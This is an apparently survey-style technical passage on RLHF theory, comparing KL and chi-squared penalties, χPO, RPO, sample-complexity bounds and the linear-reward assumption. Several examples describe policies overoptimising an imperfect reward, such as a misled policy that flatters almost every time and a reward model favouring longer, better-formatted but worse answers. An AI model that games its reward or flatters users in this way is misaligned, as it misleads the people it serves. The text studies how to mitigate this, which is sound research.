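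The difference also appears in how far each penalty lets the policy move. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β). Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and the estimated reward of the optimal policy then satisfies

r̂(y) = β · ( z + log z ) + constant, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y).

At least one response has z ≤ 1, because the probabilities sum to one. For that response, z + log z is at most 1, so no response can have z + log z above 1 + R/β, and z cannot exceed this bound either. For R = 1, the bounds are as follows.

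| β | KL penalty, e^(R/β) | With chi-squared penalty, 1 + R/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 21 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 51 |

In the four-response example with the reference that rarely flatters, adding the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 raises the true reward in the misleading case from −0.93 to −0.17. With the uniform reference, the penalty makes almost no difference at that β, because no response can become more than four times as likely as it was under the reference.

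Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called χPO, which replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z. They prove that with a suitable β, its loss of true reward relative to any target policy π is at most of order

R · e^(2R) · √( C(π) · log(N/δ) / n ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and n the number of comparisons. Only the coverage of the target policy matters, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound for pessimistic MLE, but the reward need not be linear. A similar guarantee holds for a version that fits a separate reward model and then optimises it with a smoothed chi-squared penalty, which is closer to InstructGPT's pipeline. Choosing the best β requires knowing C(π) for the target policy, and Huang and colleagues say that it is unclear how to find it from data.

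### An example where no KL penalty works well

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the KL penalty can fail. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n). One is worth 1 and the other 0, but it may be unclear from the data which is which. The rest of the time, the policy gives a response worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. The two possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the MLE may choose the wrong one.

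The table shows how much true reward each policy then loses compared with always giving the safe response.

| β | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.145 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.05, the worthless rare response gets 96% of the probability with the KL penalty alone, compared with 0.5% when the chi-squared penalty is added. A large β prevents this but leaves too much probability on the common worthless response. The KL penalty works tolerably in a narrow range around β = 0.145.

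Huang and colleagues remove that range by adding a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A β large enough to be safe on the first prompt is too large for the policy to learn this small difference. They prove that, with at least a fixed probability, every choice of β gives a loss of at least log 2/(16 log n), whereas χPO's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

The rates differ greatly, but the difference in reward is small. The lower bound for the KL penalty is 0.006 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.003 with a million. The problem also changes with n, as in Theorem 3.9, so that the rare responses stay too rare to appear reliably. The example rules out a general guarantee of this kind for the KL penalty, but it does not show how often real preference data cause the same trouble.

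Huang and colleagues provide some practical evidence from an experiment on the TL;DR summarisation data. They trained language models with DPO and χPO and measured how often the models' summaries won comparisons, averaging over three runs. The standard errors of these win rates ranged from 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

| Passes over the data | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
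|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO withstands long training and a weak penalty far better. Part of this advantage may come simply from a heavier penalty, since χPO applies the same β to two penalties instead of one. At the setting that Huang and colleagues describe as standard for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods are indistinguishable, and χPO does no better anywhere else in the table. The chi-squared penalty thus makes careless settings much less harmful, but here it did not improve on a well-chosen KL penalty.

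### The case that the KL penalty makes learning easier

Zhao and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about the KL penalty. They score a policy by its true reward minus its KL penalty, and compare that score with the highest possible one. Earlier analyses needed on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the highest score, the same as without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε samples are enough when ε is small.

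The formula for π_β shows why. A policy trained on an estimated reward falls short of the true optimum by β times the KL divergence between the two policies. Both reweight the same reference policy, so a small reward error changes the log-probabilities by about the error divided by β. The KL divergence between two similar distributions grows with the square of such changes, which makes the shortfall on the order of the squared reward error divided by β. The shortfall therefore shrinks like 1/n, because the squared error does.

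Without a KL penalty, an arbitrarily small error in the reward can reverse the order of two responses and make the greedy policy switch completely from one to the other. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error shifts only a little probability.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples on some problem, up to constants and a term for the size of the reward class. The 1/(βε) rate therefore improves on 1/ε² only when ε is smaller than β. With β = 0.02 and ε = 0.002, for example, 1/(βε) is 25,000 and 1/ε² is 250,000.

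Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a fixed dataset and a plain MLE reward are enough for the 1/ε rate. Their "greedy sampling" is not the greedy policy that picks the highest-scoring response. It means putting the estimated reward directly into the formula for π_β, with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty. This is much closer to InstructGPT's procedure than pessimistic MLE is. For true rewards between 0 and 1, the policy comes within ε of the penalised optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

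(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C_data · log(N/δ) / ε.

Here C_data measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference policy. The proof uses the ratio bound from the previous table, which keeps every candidate for the optimal policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover all the candidates, up to an exponential factor.

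The part of the formula before C_data is very large at the values of β used in practice. It is 120 when β = 1, but 8 × 10¹⁰ when β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁴⁶ when β = 0.02. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the exponential factor and leave open whether it is necessary. Their simulations used β = 1, where the factor is harmless, with only six possible responses and five-dimensional features. In those simulations, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

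### How both conclusions can be true

Huang and colleagues measure the loss of true reward, whereas the fast rates apply to true reward minus the KL penalty. In their example, the KL-penalised policy at β = 1 earns 0.19 less true reward than the safe response. Almost all of that shortfall would remain if the reward were known exactly, so the fast-rate theorems do not include that part.

To come within ε of a target policy's true reward, developers would have to reduce β as they reduce ε. If the target's KL divergence from the reference policy is K, the penalty can lower the true reward by up to βK, so β must be at most about ε/K. The quantity 1/(βε) then becomes K/ε², and the advantage of the faster rate disappears.

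The KL penalty fails badly in Huang and colleagues' example when β is below 1/(2 log n). Wu and colleagues' guarantee is uninformative there because of its exponential factor. At β = 1/(2 log n), e^(2/β) equals n⁴, so their theorem would require far more than the n comparisons available. If β stays fixed while n grows, the rare responses eventually become too rare to matter, and the policy approaches the penalised optimum.

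The guarantee also depends on coverage. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, the dataset never includes the best response, so C_data is infinite for the uniform reference policy and the theorem gives no guarantee. Removing that response would not help. C_data uses separate frequencies for the first and second response in each pair, and the plain response appears in only one comparison, so its frequency in one position is zero. Wu and colleagues describe their requirement as coverage of a single policy, but that policy is the reference policy, which gives some probability to every response that training could favour, so the data must cover all those responses. Huang and colleagues require coverage only of the policy they want to match.

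The next table compares the guarantees, with R as the width of the range of possible rewards.

| Method | Loss measured in | What the data must cover | Comparisons needed | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic MLE, Zhu and colleagues | True reward | Feature directions of the target policy | 1/ε² | e^(2R) |
| χPO, Huang and colleagues | True reward | Responses of the target policy | 1/ε² | e^(4R) |
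| Two rounds of sampling, Zhao and colleagues | Reward minus KL cost | Feature directions of all responses | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | e^R |
| Plain MLE and KL penalty, Wu and colleagues | Reward minus KL cost | Responses of the reference policy | 1/(βε) | e^(2/β), for R = 1 |

The same distinctions reconcile two results about preferences that no reward function can describe, such as cyclical ones. The usual aim here is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of one such policy is not enough, because any algorithm can be left with a constant error, however many comparisons it has. Wu and colleagues prove a 1/ε rate for general preferences, but they again include the KL penalty when judging policies, and they require coverage of the reference policy. Their bound also has a constant that contains e^(8/β).

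The fast rates support part of InstructGPT's recipe. If developers want the best policy near a good reference policy, and β is not small compared with the range of rewards, a plain MLE is adequate without pessimism. The rates do not show that a weak KL penalty protects a policy that has moved far from its reference.

### A fine-tuning loss as an adversarial regulariser

Another way to strengthen the KL penalty is to keep training the policy to imitate good responses while it learns from preferences. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) shows that this imitation loss can implement pessimism.

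They start with a game between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward. The adversary tries to lower the policy's score relative to a fixed baseline policy, but is penalised for any reward that fits the human comparisons poorly. The policy maximises its score against this adversary, minus a KL penalty. If a response's reward is well measured, the adversary can't lower its score much without contradicting the data. The adversary thus serves the same purpose as the confidence set in pessimistic MLE.

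Solving this game directly is impractical for a language model, but under certain conditions the order of the two players can be reversed. The policy then responds to a known reward r, and its best response is π_β. Substituting this solution leaves the adversary minimising

η · E_base[ β log Z − r(y) ] + (the BTL loss of r),

where η sets the weight of the game relative to the data and E_base averages over the baseline policy's responses. By the formula for π_β, β log Z − r(y) equals −β log( π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ). The reference probability is fixed, so minimising this term means raising the policy's probability of the baseline responses, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. The BTL loss, written in terms of the policy, is the DPO loss. The resulting method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), simply adds the two losses.

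Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of an imitation loss with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beats the second. The reference policy gives the first two equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two, so a policy that gives the third response half the time still minimizes the loss. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred response makes the policy give that response every time. Changing β in DPO changes how strongly each comparison moves the policy, but the imitation loss moves it in a different direction.

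The game has the familiar guarantee that the loss of true reward relative to a target policy shrinks like 1/√n if the data cover the difference between the target and the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the choice of reference vector does in pessimistic MLE. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. In the four-response example, nearly all of these are flattering, so imitating them would reinforce the flattery.

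Liu and colleagues followed the training setups of two public chat models made with DPO, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, but replaced DPO with RPO. They report that RPO reduced the drop DPO causes in the probability of preferred responses, and that it did better than DPO both on data like the training data and on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Other researchers had already combined DPO with an imitation loss for practical reasons, so the explanation is the main new element.

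Huang and colleagues dispute how far that explanation extends. Reversing the order of the players roughly requires that the adversary can choose a compromise between any two rewards. Linear rewards allow this, but neural networks in general do not. In Huang and colleagues' example, only two rewards are available and the imitation loss can't distinguish between them, so RPO fails however heavily it weights that loss. If the adversary could choose the average of the two, both rare responses would score 0.5, the same as the safe one, so favouring either would not increase the policy's score. The proof therefore works best under the linear assumption that Zhu and colleagues made. For a neural network, the benchmark results show that the method can help, but they don't show that it does so by implementing pessimism.

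### Fresh comparisons from the trained policy

All these methods use a fixed dataset, except the one from Zhao and colleagues. If developers can collect new comparisons during training, the data don't have to cover everything in advance. Zhao and colleagues collect comparisons in two rounds. In the first, they compare the reference policy's responses, fit a reward and train an intermediate policy. In the second, they compare that policy's responses and refit the reward on all the data.

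The first round only has to estimate the reward to within about β for every response. That accuracy keeps the intermediate policy's probabilities within a factor of e⁴, or about 55, of those of any policy that matters later. The second round can therefore measure the reward on the responses the final policy is likely to produce. Coverage affects only the first round, which takes on the order of D²/β² comparisons, and does not multiply the 1/(βε) comparisons in the second.

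With D² = 4,096, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are about 410,000 and 1,000. Both must be multiplied by e^R and by a factor for the complexity of the reward class, which is roughly proportional to d for linear rewards. The second round needs far fewer samples than the first, but the first still needs a large number, which grows with the square of 1/β.

In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed another way to relax the coverage requirement. According to Zhao and colleagues, Song's condition limits probability ratios only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, when rewards lie between 0 and R. This relaxes the requirement less than it seems to. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within it can still give a fifth of its probability to a single response that has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues show that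 on the order of C/(βε) comparisons are enough under this condition, where C is the largest ratio allowed, compared with C²/ε² in the earlier analysis.

Results for repeated rounds of feedback have improved in a similar way. Wu and colleagues credit Xiong and colleagues with the first provably efficient algorithm for KL-penalised RLHF, in 2023, which needed on the order of 1/ε² comparisons and an explicit allowance for uncertainty. In 2025, two papers by Zhao's group and collaborators reduced this to order 1/ε, one for online learning with a bonus for uncertain responses and the other for fixed data with pessimism. Wu and colleagues then proved that online learning achieves the same rate with the plain MLE, although their bound includes a factor of e^(1/β).

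Their online algorithm takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. The four-response example shows why this helps. With the reference policy that rarely flatters and β = 0.1, the misled policy flatters almost every time. Two responses from that policy would almost always both flatter, so comparing them would reveal nothing about flattery. If one response came from the reference policy, 98% of the pairs would compare a flattering response with one that isn't, and a few dozen comparisons would probably correct the error.

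## Is a language model's reward linear in known, fixed features?

Zhu and colleagues prove their guarantees by assuming that the true reward is linear in known, fixed features, except in an appendix on nonlinear rewards. For a language model, these features usually come from the pretrained network. How well this assumption describes real reward models depends on their architecture, how developers train them, and what people prefer.

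### The case for linearity

In most reward models the new final layer, called the head, is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state. According to Liu and colleagues, this state often comes from the token that marks the end of the response, though developers can also combine the states of several tokens. The number of features, d, is the state's dimension, which Liu and colleagues list for a dozen models.

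| Feature dimension | Models |
|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small, T5-base |
| 1,024 | GPT-2 medium, T5-large |
| 1,280 | GPT-2 large |
| 4,096 | LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5-XXL |
| 5,120 | LLaMA 13B |
| 8,192 | LLaMA 70B |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 175B |

The feature dimension grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. LLaMA 70B has ten times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B but only twice as many features, so the bound in Lemma 3.1 rises by a factor of only 1.4. If the reward were linear in these features, developers could move to a far larger language model with only a slightly weaker statistical guarantee. Linearity would also help explain why 33,207 rankings were enough for InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, since they would have to determine only a few thousand weights.

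A linear head is also less restrictive than it sounds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the layers below the head can compute very complicated functions of the text. It also cites the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent many high-level concepts approximately as directions in the hidden state. If rudeness corresponds to such a direction, a linear head can penalise it. However, the hypothesis is about how networks represent concepts, and people's overall reward might still depend on those concepts in a way that no weighted sum captures.

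Some reward models have a more complicated head. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, examines two models, one of which is ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so its reward is linear in the 19 scores for any one prompt but not across prompts.

### Linear head, fixed features and realizability

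Developers build most reward models with a linear last layer, but this does not imply that the features stay fixed during training. In InstructGPT the features changed, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A linear last layer also does not imply realizability, the assumption that some weighting of the fixed features reproduces people's true reward exactly, apart from a constant for each prompt.

Latham and Moharrami (2026) reuse Lemma 3.1 in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. They note that φ can be highly nonlinear, such as a frozen neural network, but that fitting a linear head to it does not establish realizability, meaning that the true reward is linear in φ. The MLE returns the best-fitting weights even if no weights fit well.

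For example, suppose people prefer a hedged answer when a question is unanswerable and a committed answer otherwise, with a reward gap of 1 in each case, so that they choose the preferred answer about 73% of the time. One feature records whether the question is answerable, and another records whether the response hedges. Two responses to the same prompt share the first feature and can differ only in the second, so the same weight on hedging applies to both kinds of question. If 70% of the questions are answerable, people choose the hedged answer in 0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 73% ≈ 41% of comparisons, and the fitted weight is ln(0.41/0.59) ≈ −0.37.

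This reward model always prefers the committed answer. It predicts 59% of people's choices, which is better than chance, but it gets the order wrong on every unanswerable question. More comparisons would only make the estimated weight of −0.37 more precise. If 70% of the questions were unanswerable, the weight would be +0.37, so the fitted reward depends on the mix of prompts. Latham and Moharrami warn that under misspecification, when realizability fails, this kind of error need not shrink as the data grow.

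Adding a feature that equals 1 only when a response hedges on an unanswerable question would make this reward exactly linear. A language model computes its hidden state from the prompt and the response together, so the state may well contain such a feature, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

A reward model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether realizability holds, because people's choices are partly random. InstructGPT's reward model was right about 72% of the time, while a perfect predictor would have scored somewhere between 73% and 84%. The shortfall could come from misspecification, limited data or both. It is more informative to train a linear head, a nonlinear head and the whole network on the same data and compare the results. If the reward is linear in the fixed features, then with enough data neither the nonlinear head nor the fully trained network can predict better than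 the linear head. If either still predicted better as the data grew, that would be evidence against realizability.

### Experiments with frozen features

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trains reward models both ways. It uses rm-static, a dataset of 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses with human judgements, and SHP, whose responses were written by people. In each setting it compares ordinary training with training under an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many of the head's weights to zero. The following accuracies on new comparisons come from full fine-tuning, which changes all layers.

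| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The penalty adds about one point of accuracy, and part of that comes from reporting the penalty strength with the highest average accuracy. The researchers reported a gain of at least three points when they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a linear head on its 2,048 features.

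Statistical theory predicts this difference. When there are fewer than about twice as many comparisons as features, some set of weights can usually reproduce every choice in the data, even if the choices are random. The MLE then has no finite value unless something limits the weights. The frozen runs described in the paper have 2,048 features, so the threshold is about 4,096 comparisons. Both runs fall below it, with 800 and 3,200 comparisons.

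On rm-static, the penalised head used about 92 of the 2,048 features with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200. If the true reward depended on only k features, the best achievable squared error would be of order k·log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. For k = 154, k·log(d/k) is about 400, so roughly a fifth as many comparisons would be enough to reach the same error. But we still don't know how many features people's reward depends on, because the researchers weakened the penalty as n grew, which lets in more features.

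These experiments show that a linear head on frozen features can learn something useful from a few thousand comparisons. They do not measure how much freezing the other layers reduces performance, because the paper compares penalised with unpenalised training in each setting but does not compare frozen with full training at the same sample size.

*OR Else* (2026) uses a nonlinear head, with one hidden layer and about a million parameters, on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. After three passes over 8,000 comparisons, the head predicted only 60–61% of the choices in its training data. In the sparsity experiments, full fine-tuning of the same language model did better on new comparisons than this head did on its training data, but the two datasets may have been quite different.

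This accuracy is so low that the nonlinear head's training must have stopped well short of the best fit. An ordinary least-squares fit with 2,048 generic features would match about 72% of 8,000 coin flips by memorising them, and the nonlinear head could have memorised at least as much. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the frozen features contain what people care about, or whether a nonlinear head has an advantage.

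The most favourable result for frozen features comes from models that process images as well as text. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models that use a linear head on frozen features, trained on comparisons created by altering image captions. The signals the head learned depended on which layer supplied the features and which comparisons were used in training. Choosing φ is therefore a modelling decision, even when φ stays fixed afterwards.

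The same work also found that retraining the head on checked policy outputs improved the choice of captions but lowered accuracy on the benchmark. If one linear reward were correct for both sets of comparisons, the same weights would fit both, and with enough data there would be no trade-off. The trade-off may therefore be a sign of misspecification, but it could also arise because the benchmark and the checks reward different qualities, or because the head had too little data.

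### What training the other layers adds

Duan and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence from reward models trained on Unified-Feedback, a dataset of preferences over a wide range of dialogues, and tested on 8,000 held-out comparisons. They used LoRA, which keeps a network's original weights but trains small additions to them, so the features still change. The accuracies below are for a standard linear head trained with the BTL loss.

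| Starting model | 40,000 comparisons | 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.5% | 76.6% |

Switching to the newer language model helped more than collecting ten times as much data. A linear head on d = 4,096 fixed features, fitted to n = 400,000 comparisons, would have an expected loss about d/(2n) ≈ 0.005 above the lowest loss any weights can achieve. This sampling error is too small to explain the remaining 4.5-point gap between the two models. If people's reward were linear in both models' initial features, a fully trained linear head on either model should come close to the same ceiling.

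Either Gemma 2B's features lack something that people care about, or training stopped too early. A second comparison in the paper makes early stopping a serious possibility. Duan and colleagues' method replaces the linear head with a nonlinear one that computes sparse, non-negative features and weighs them. With 400,000 comparisons, it reached 77.0% on Gemma 2B and 78.8% on Gemma 2 2B, which reduces the gap between the two models to 1.8 points. But they trained it with five times the standard head's learning rate, so its advantage could come from the nonlinearity, the sparsity or faster training.

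They also show that accuracy on typical comparisons can be misleading. On a set of test pairs where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the standard Gemma 2B reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons was right only 33.6% of the time, well below chance. Its scores on this set had a correlation of 0.49 with response length. As with hedging, the model had learned a rule that works on average and applied it where it fails. The cause could be misspecification or a shortage of such pairs in the training data, and we can't tell which from a single accuracy figure.

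A linear or otherwise simple head is easier to defend when the features come from a network already trained on preferences. Duan and colleagues started from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a finished reward model that scored 93.1% on RewardBench, and fitted their new head on another preference dataset. The score rose only to 93.6%. They call this full fine-tuning, but they report in their appendix that they updated only the head. If so, the finished model's features already contained nearly everything the benchmark measures.

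*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) likewise trains linear classifiers on the hidden states of trained reward models to test whether the models capture different aspects of quality. The top layer consistently does better than lower layers. This supports using a linear head on that layer, but only in networks already trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues take φ from the network before that training.

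### Do the features move during reward training?

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted quickly after one pass over the training data. This is indirect evidence that its features changed considerably during training. Its rankings were equivalent to at least 120,000 independent comparisons. If its 4,096 features had been fixed, the loss on the training data would have been only about 4,096/120,000 ≈ 0.03 lower than the loss on new comparisons, even after unlimited passes. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The layers that compute the features had probably begun to memorise individual comparisons, which a few thousand weights could not have done.

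*reward-lens* traces where a preference appears within two finished reward models, one of them a later version of the Skywork model. It applies the reward head to each layer and records when the score gap between two responses first reaches half its final value. In the 32-layer Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. Most of the score gap therefore emerges in the last few layers. The experiment did not include the language model that the reward model was trained from, so it can't show whether reward training created this pattern or the reward model inherited it.

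Theorists sometimes assume that the features do not move even when practitioners train the whole network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) makes this assumption to analyse how one comparison affects the scores of other responses. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, a small training step of size η changes the score of another response with hidden state h by approximately

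η · (1 − p) · h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where p is the probability that the reward model already gave to the person's choice. The score rises if h is closer in direction to the preferred response than to the rejected one. With a trained head and fixed features, the formula is exact for plain gradient descent. For a network whose features also change, it leaves out part of the effect.

### Linearity in the initial gradients

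A form of linearity can survive even if every layer changes, provided that each parameter changes only a little. Write w for all the parameters of the reward model and w₀ for their values before reward training. For small changes,

r_w(x, y) ≈ r_w₀(x, y) + (w − w₀) · ∇r_w₀(x, y).

The gradient ∇r_w₀(x, y) has one entry per parameter, which measures how much the score would change if that parameter increased slightly. It depends only on the initial network, so it is a known, fixed feature map. The change w − w₀ replaces θ, and minimising the BTL loss is again a convex problem. A comparison's effect on another response has the same form as before, with these gradients replacing the hidden states. The inner product of two such gradients is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and training that stays close to this approximation is in the kernel regime.

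Realizability is more plausible in the kernel regime because a reward model with 6 billion parameters has 6 billion gradient features, compared with about 4,096 features in the last hidden state. The gradients of earlier layers may capture a combination, such as hedging on an unanswerable question, that is missing from the last hidden state.

Inserting this number into Lemma 3.1 makes the bound useless. With 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 245 before dividing by γ, while rewards with LB = 3 allow an error of at most 12. The proof can do better by counting only the directions in which the data vary appreciably. If σᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure the variation in each direction, the noise depends on the effective dimension

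d_eff = Σᵢ σᵢ / (σᵢ + λ).

A direction with variation far above λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one with variation far below λ adds almost nothing. For example, if the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i² and λ is 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 157, even with billions of features. The theory would then be informative again, as long as the parameters change little enough to keep the lemma's λB² term small. Whether the gradients of real reward models have eigenvalues that shrink this fast is an empirical question.

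The main evidence that language models can stay in the kernel regime comes from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). They extended the theory to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and tested it on 14 language tasks. They focused on training with very small datasets, sometimes only a few dozen examples. Fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicts when they framed the task as filling in a missing word. For example, a sentiment classifier can read a review followed by "It was" and predict "great" or "terrible".

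The kernel regime is less likely to hold for InstructGPT's reward model than under Malladi and colleagues' approach, which uses the word predictions the model learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues replaced InstructGPT's word-prediction layer with a new head. They also trained the reward model on about 200,000 or more pairs, so its parameters could change more.

The new head creates a further problem, because the gradient features of the earlier layers are proportional to its weights. If the head starts at zero, those features are all zero, and the linear approximation reduces to a linear head on the last hidden state. If it starts with small random weights, the gradient features change substantially as the head learns. Suppose the score for input x is u · v · x, where u is the head weight and v is an earlier weight, and training changes u from 0.1 to 1 and v from 1 to 1.5. The true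 score becomes 1.5x, but the linear approximation gives 0.1x + 0.9x + 0.05x = 1.05x. It misses most of the effect of changing v because it uses u's initial value.

Fitting the head on frozen features before gently fine-tuning the whole network should reduce this problem, because the gradient features would then depend on a head that already reflects people's preferences. A reward model that overfits could still be in the kernel regime, since a linear model with billions of gradient features can easily memorise comparisons. But Malladi and colleagues studied other tasks, so their results do not establish that reward training stays in this regime.

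### Where the assumption is a fair approximation

The linear-reward assumption fits best when developers choose interpretable features in advance. *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, uses a weighted sum of rubric scores as the reward. The assumption is also reasonable for a linear head on a frozen language model. In both cases the features are fixed by design, and the only doubt is about realizability, which means that some linear function of those features matches the true reward. Developers can test realizability by checking whether a well-trained nonlinear head on the same features predicts new comparisons better than a linear one, especially comparisons of the policy's own responses.

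Refitting only the head of a finished reward model also treats the features as fixed, as do methods that estimate uncertainty from the last layer. Realizability is more plausible here because training on preferences has already shaped the features. But the head should be refit on comparisons that weren't used to learn the features. Lemma 3.1 requires the noise in people's choices to average out given the features, and features learned from the same choices may have absorbed some of that noise. Developers can hold back part of the data for refitting the head.

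The assumption of fixed features poorly describes full fine-tuning and LoRA, which train the features and the head together. Latham and Moharrami say that the bound for the MLE does not automatically apply to such reward models. Theories that allow nonlinear rewards must replace d with a broader measure of complexity. InstructGPT's reward model also learned its features and head together, so the linear theory could describe it only if training stayed in the kernel regime. The relevant dimension would then be the effective dimension of the gradients rather than the size of the last hidden state, which is a few thousand.

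## What guarantees remain when the reward is not linear?

A nonlinear reward is still realizable if some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces it exactly. The MLE can then in principle recover it from enough comparisons, although the known guarantees are weaker than for linear rewards. If no setting reproduces the true reward, more comparisons can't remove the error, and the reward that the MLE approaches depends on which responses people compared.

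### Nonlinear rewards that the model can represent

Zhu and colleagues extend Lemma 3.1 to nonlinear rewards in an appendix. They consider a reward with d parameters θ, again of length at most B. For every response and every allowed θ, the reward is at most α₀ in absolute value, its gradient with respect to θ has length at most α₁, and its matrix of second derivatives has norm at most α₂. The constant α₂ limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change, and it is zero for a linear reward. According to Theorem A.2, with probability at least 1 − δ,

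‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B) B² ),

where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2α₀) + e^(2α₀)). Differences between gradients at θ* replace the feature differences in Σ. When α₂ is zero, this is Lemma 3.1.

The terms with α₂ do not shrink as n grows. Suppose α₀ = α₁ = 3 and B = 1, which matches LB = 3 in the linear case, and C = 1. Once α₂ exceeds about 0.35, the bound stays above 12 at every sample size. The assumptions already rule out errors above 12, so the theorem is then uninformative. An α₂ of 0.35 is mild curvature, because a gradient of length up to 3 changes by at most 0.35 between the centre of the parameter set and its edge.

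This doesn't mean that the MLE approaches the wrong reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss, with or without linearity. If people prefer A to B with probability p* and the reward model predicts p, the expected loss on that pair is

H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p),

where H(p*) is the entropy of the choice, which no reward model can reduce. For p* = 0.73 the entropy is 0.58, and a model that predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The KL term is zero when p equals p*, as it does on every pair under the true reward.

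The constant term arises because a nonlinear reward adds a second term to the curvature of the loss. Besides the p(1 − p) term of the linear case, each comparison contributes (p − c) times a matrix of second derivatives of the reward, where c records the person's choice. At the true parameters, p − c averages zero, so these extra terms should largely cancel. The proof of Theorem A.2 ignores this cancellation and bounds the extra terms by their largest possible size.

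Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the cancellation to obtain a bound that shrinks to zero like 1/√n. Their proof needs further conditions, and some conditions of this kind are unavoidable. For example, if the reward has the form θ²φ and the true θ is 1, then a θ of −1 gives exactly the same rewards, so no number of comparisons can tell the two apart. Yet the parameter error in the norm of Theorem A.2 is 4 when φ differs by 1 between the compared responses. Neural networks have many such duplicates, because swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves every output unchanged. Chen and colleagues exclude such duplicates by requiring B to be small relative to the curvature of the reward.

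Chen and colleagues also require the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be positive, so the comparisons must provide information about every direction in parameter space. Under that condition, the greedy policy approaches the best policy without pessimism, much as it does for a linear reward with good coverage. But Σ is an average of n rank-one matrices, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters would need at least 6 billion comparisons to meet this condition. In many networks, no number of comparisons would be enough, because scaling up the weights of one layer and scaling down those of the next can leave every output unchanged, which gives Σ a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is vacuous in that case.

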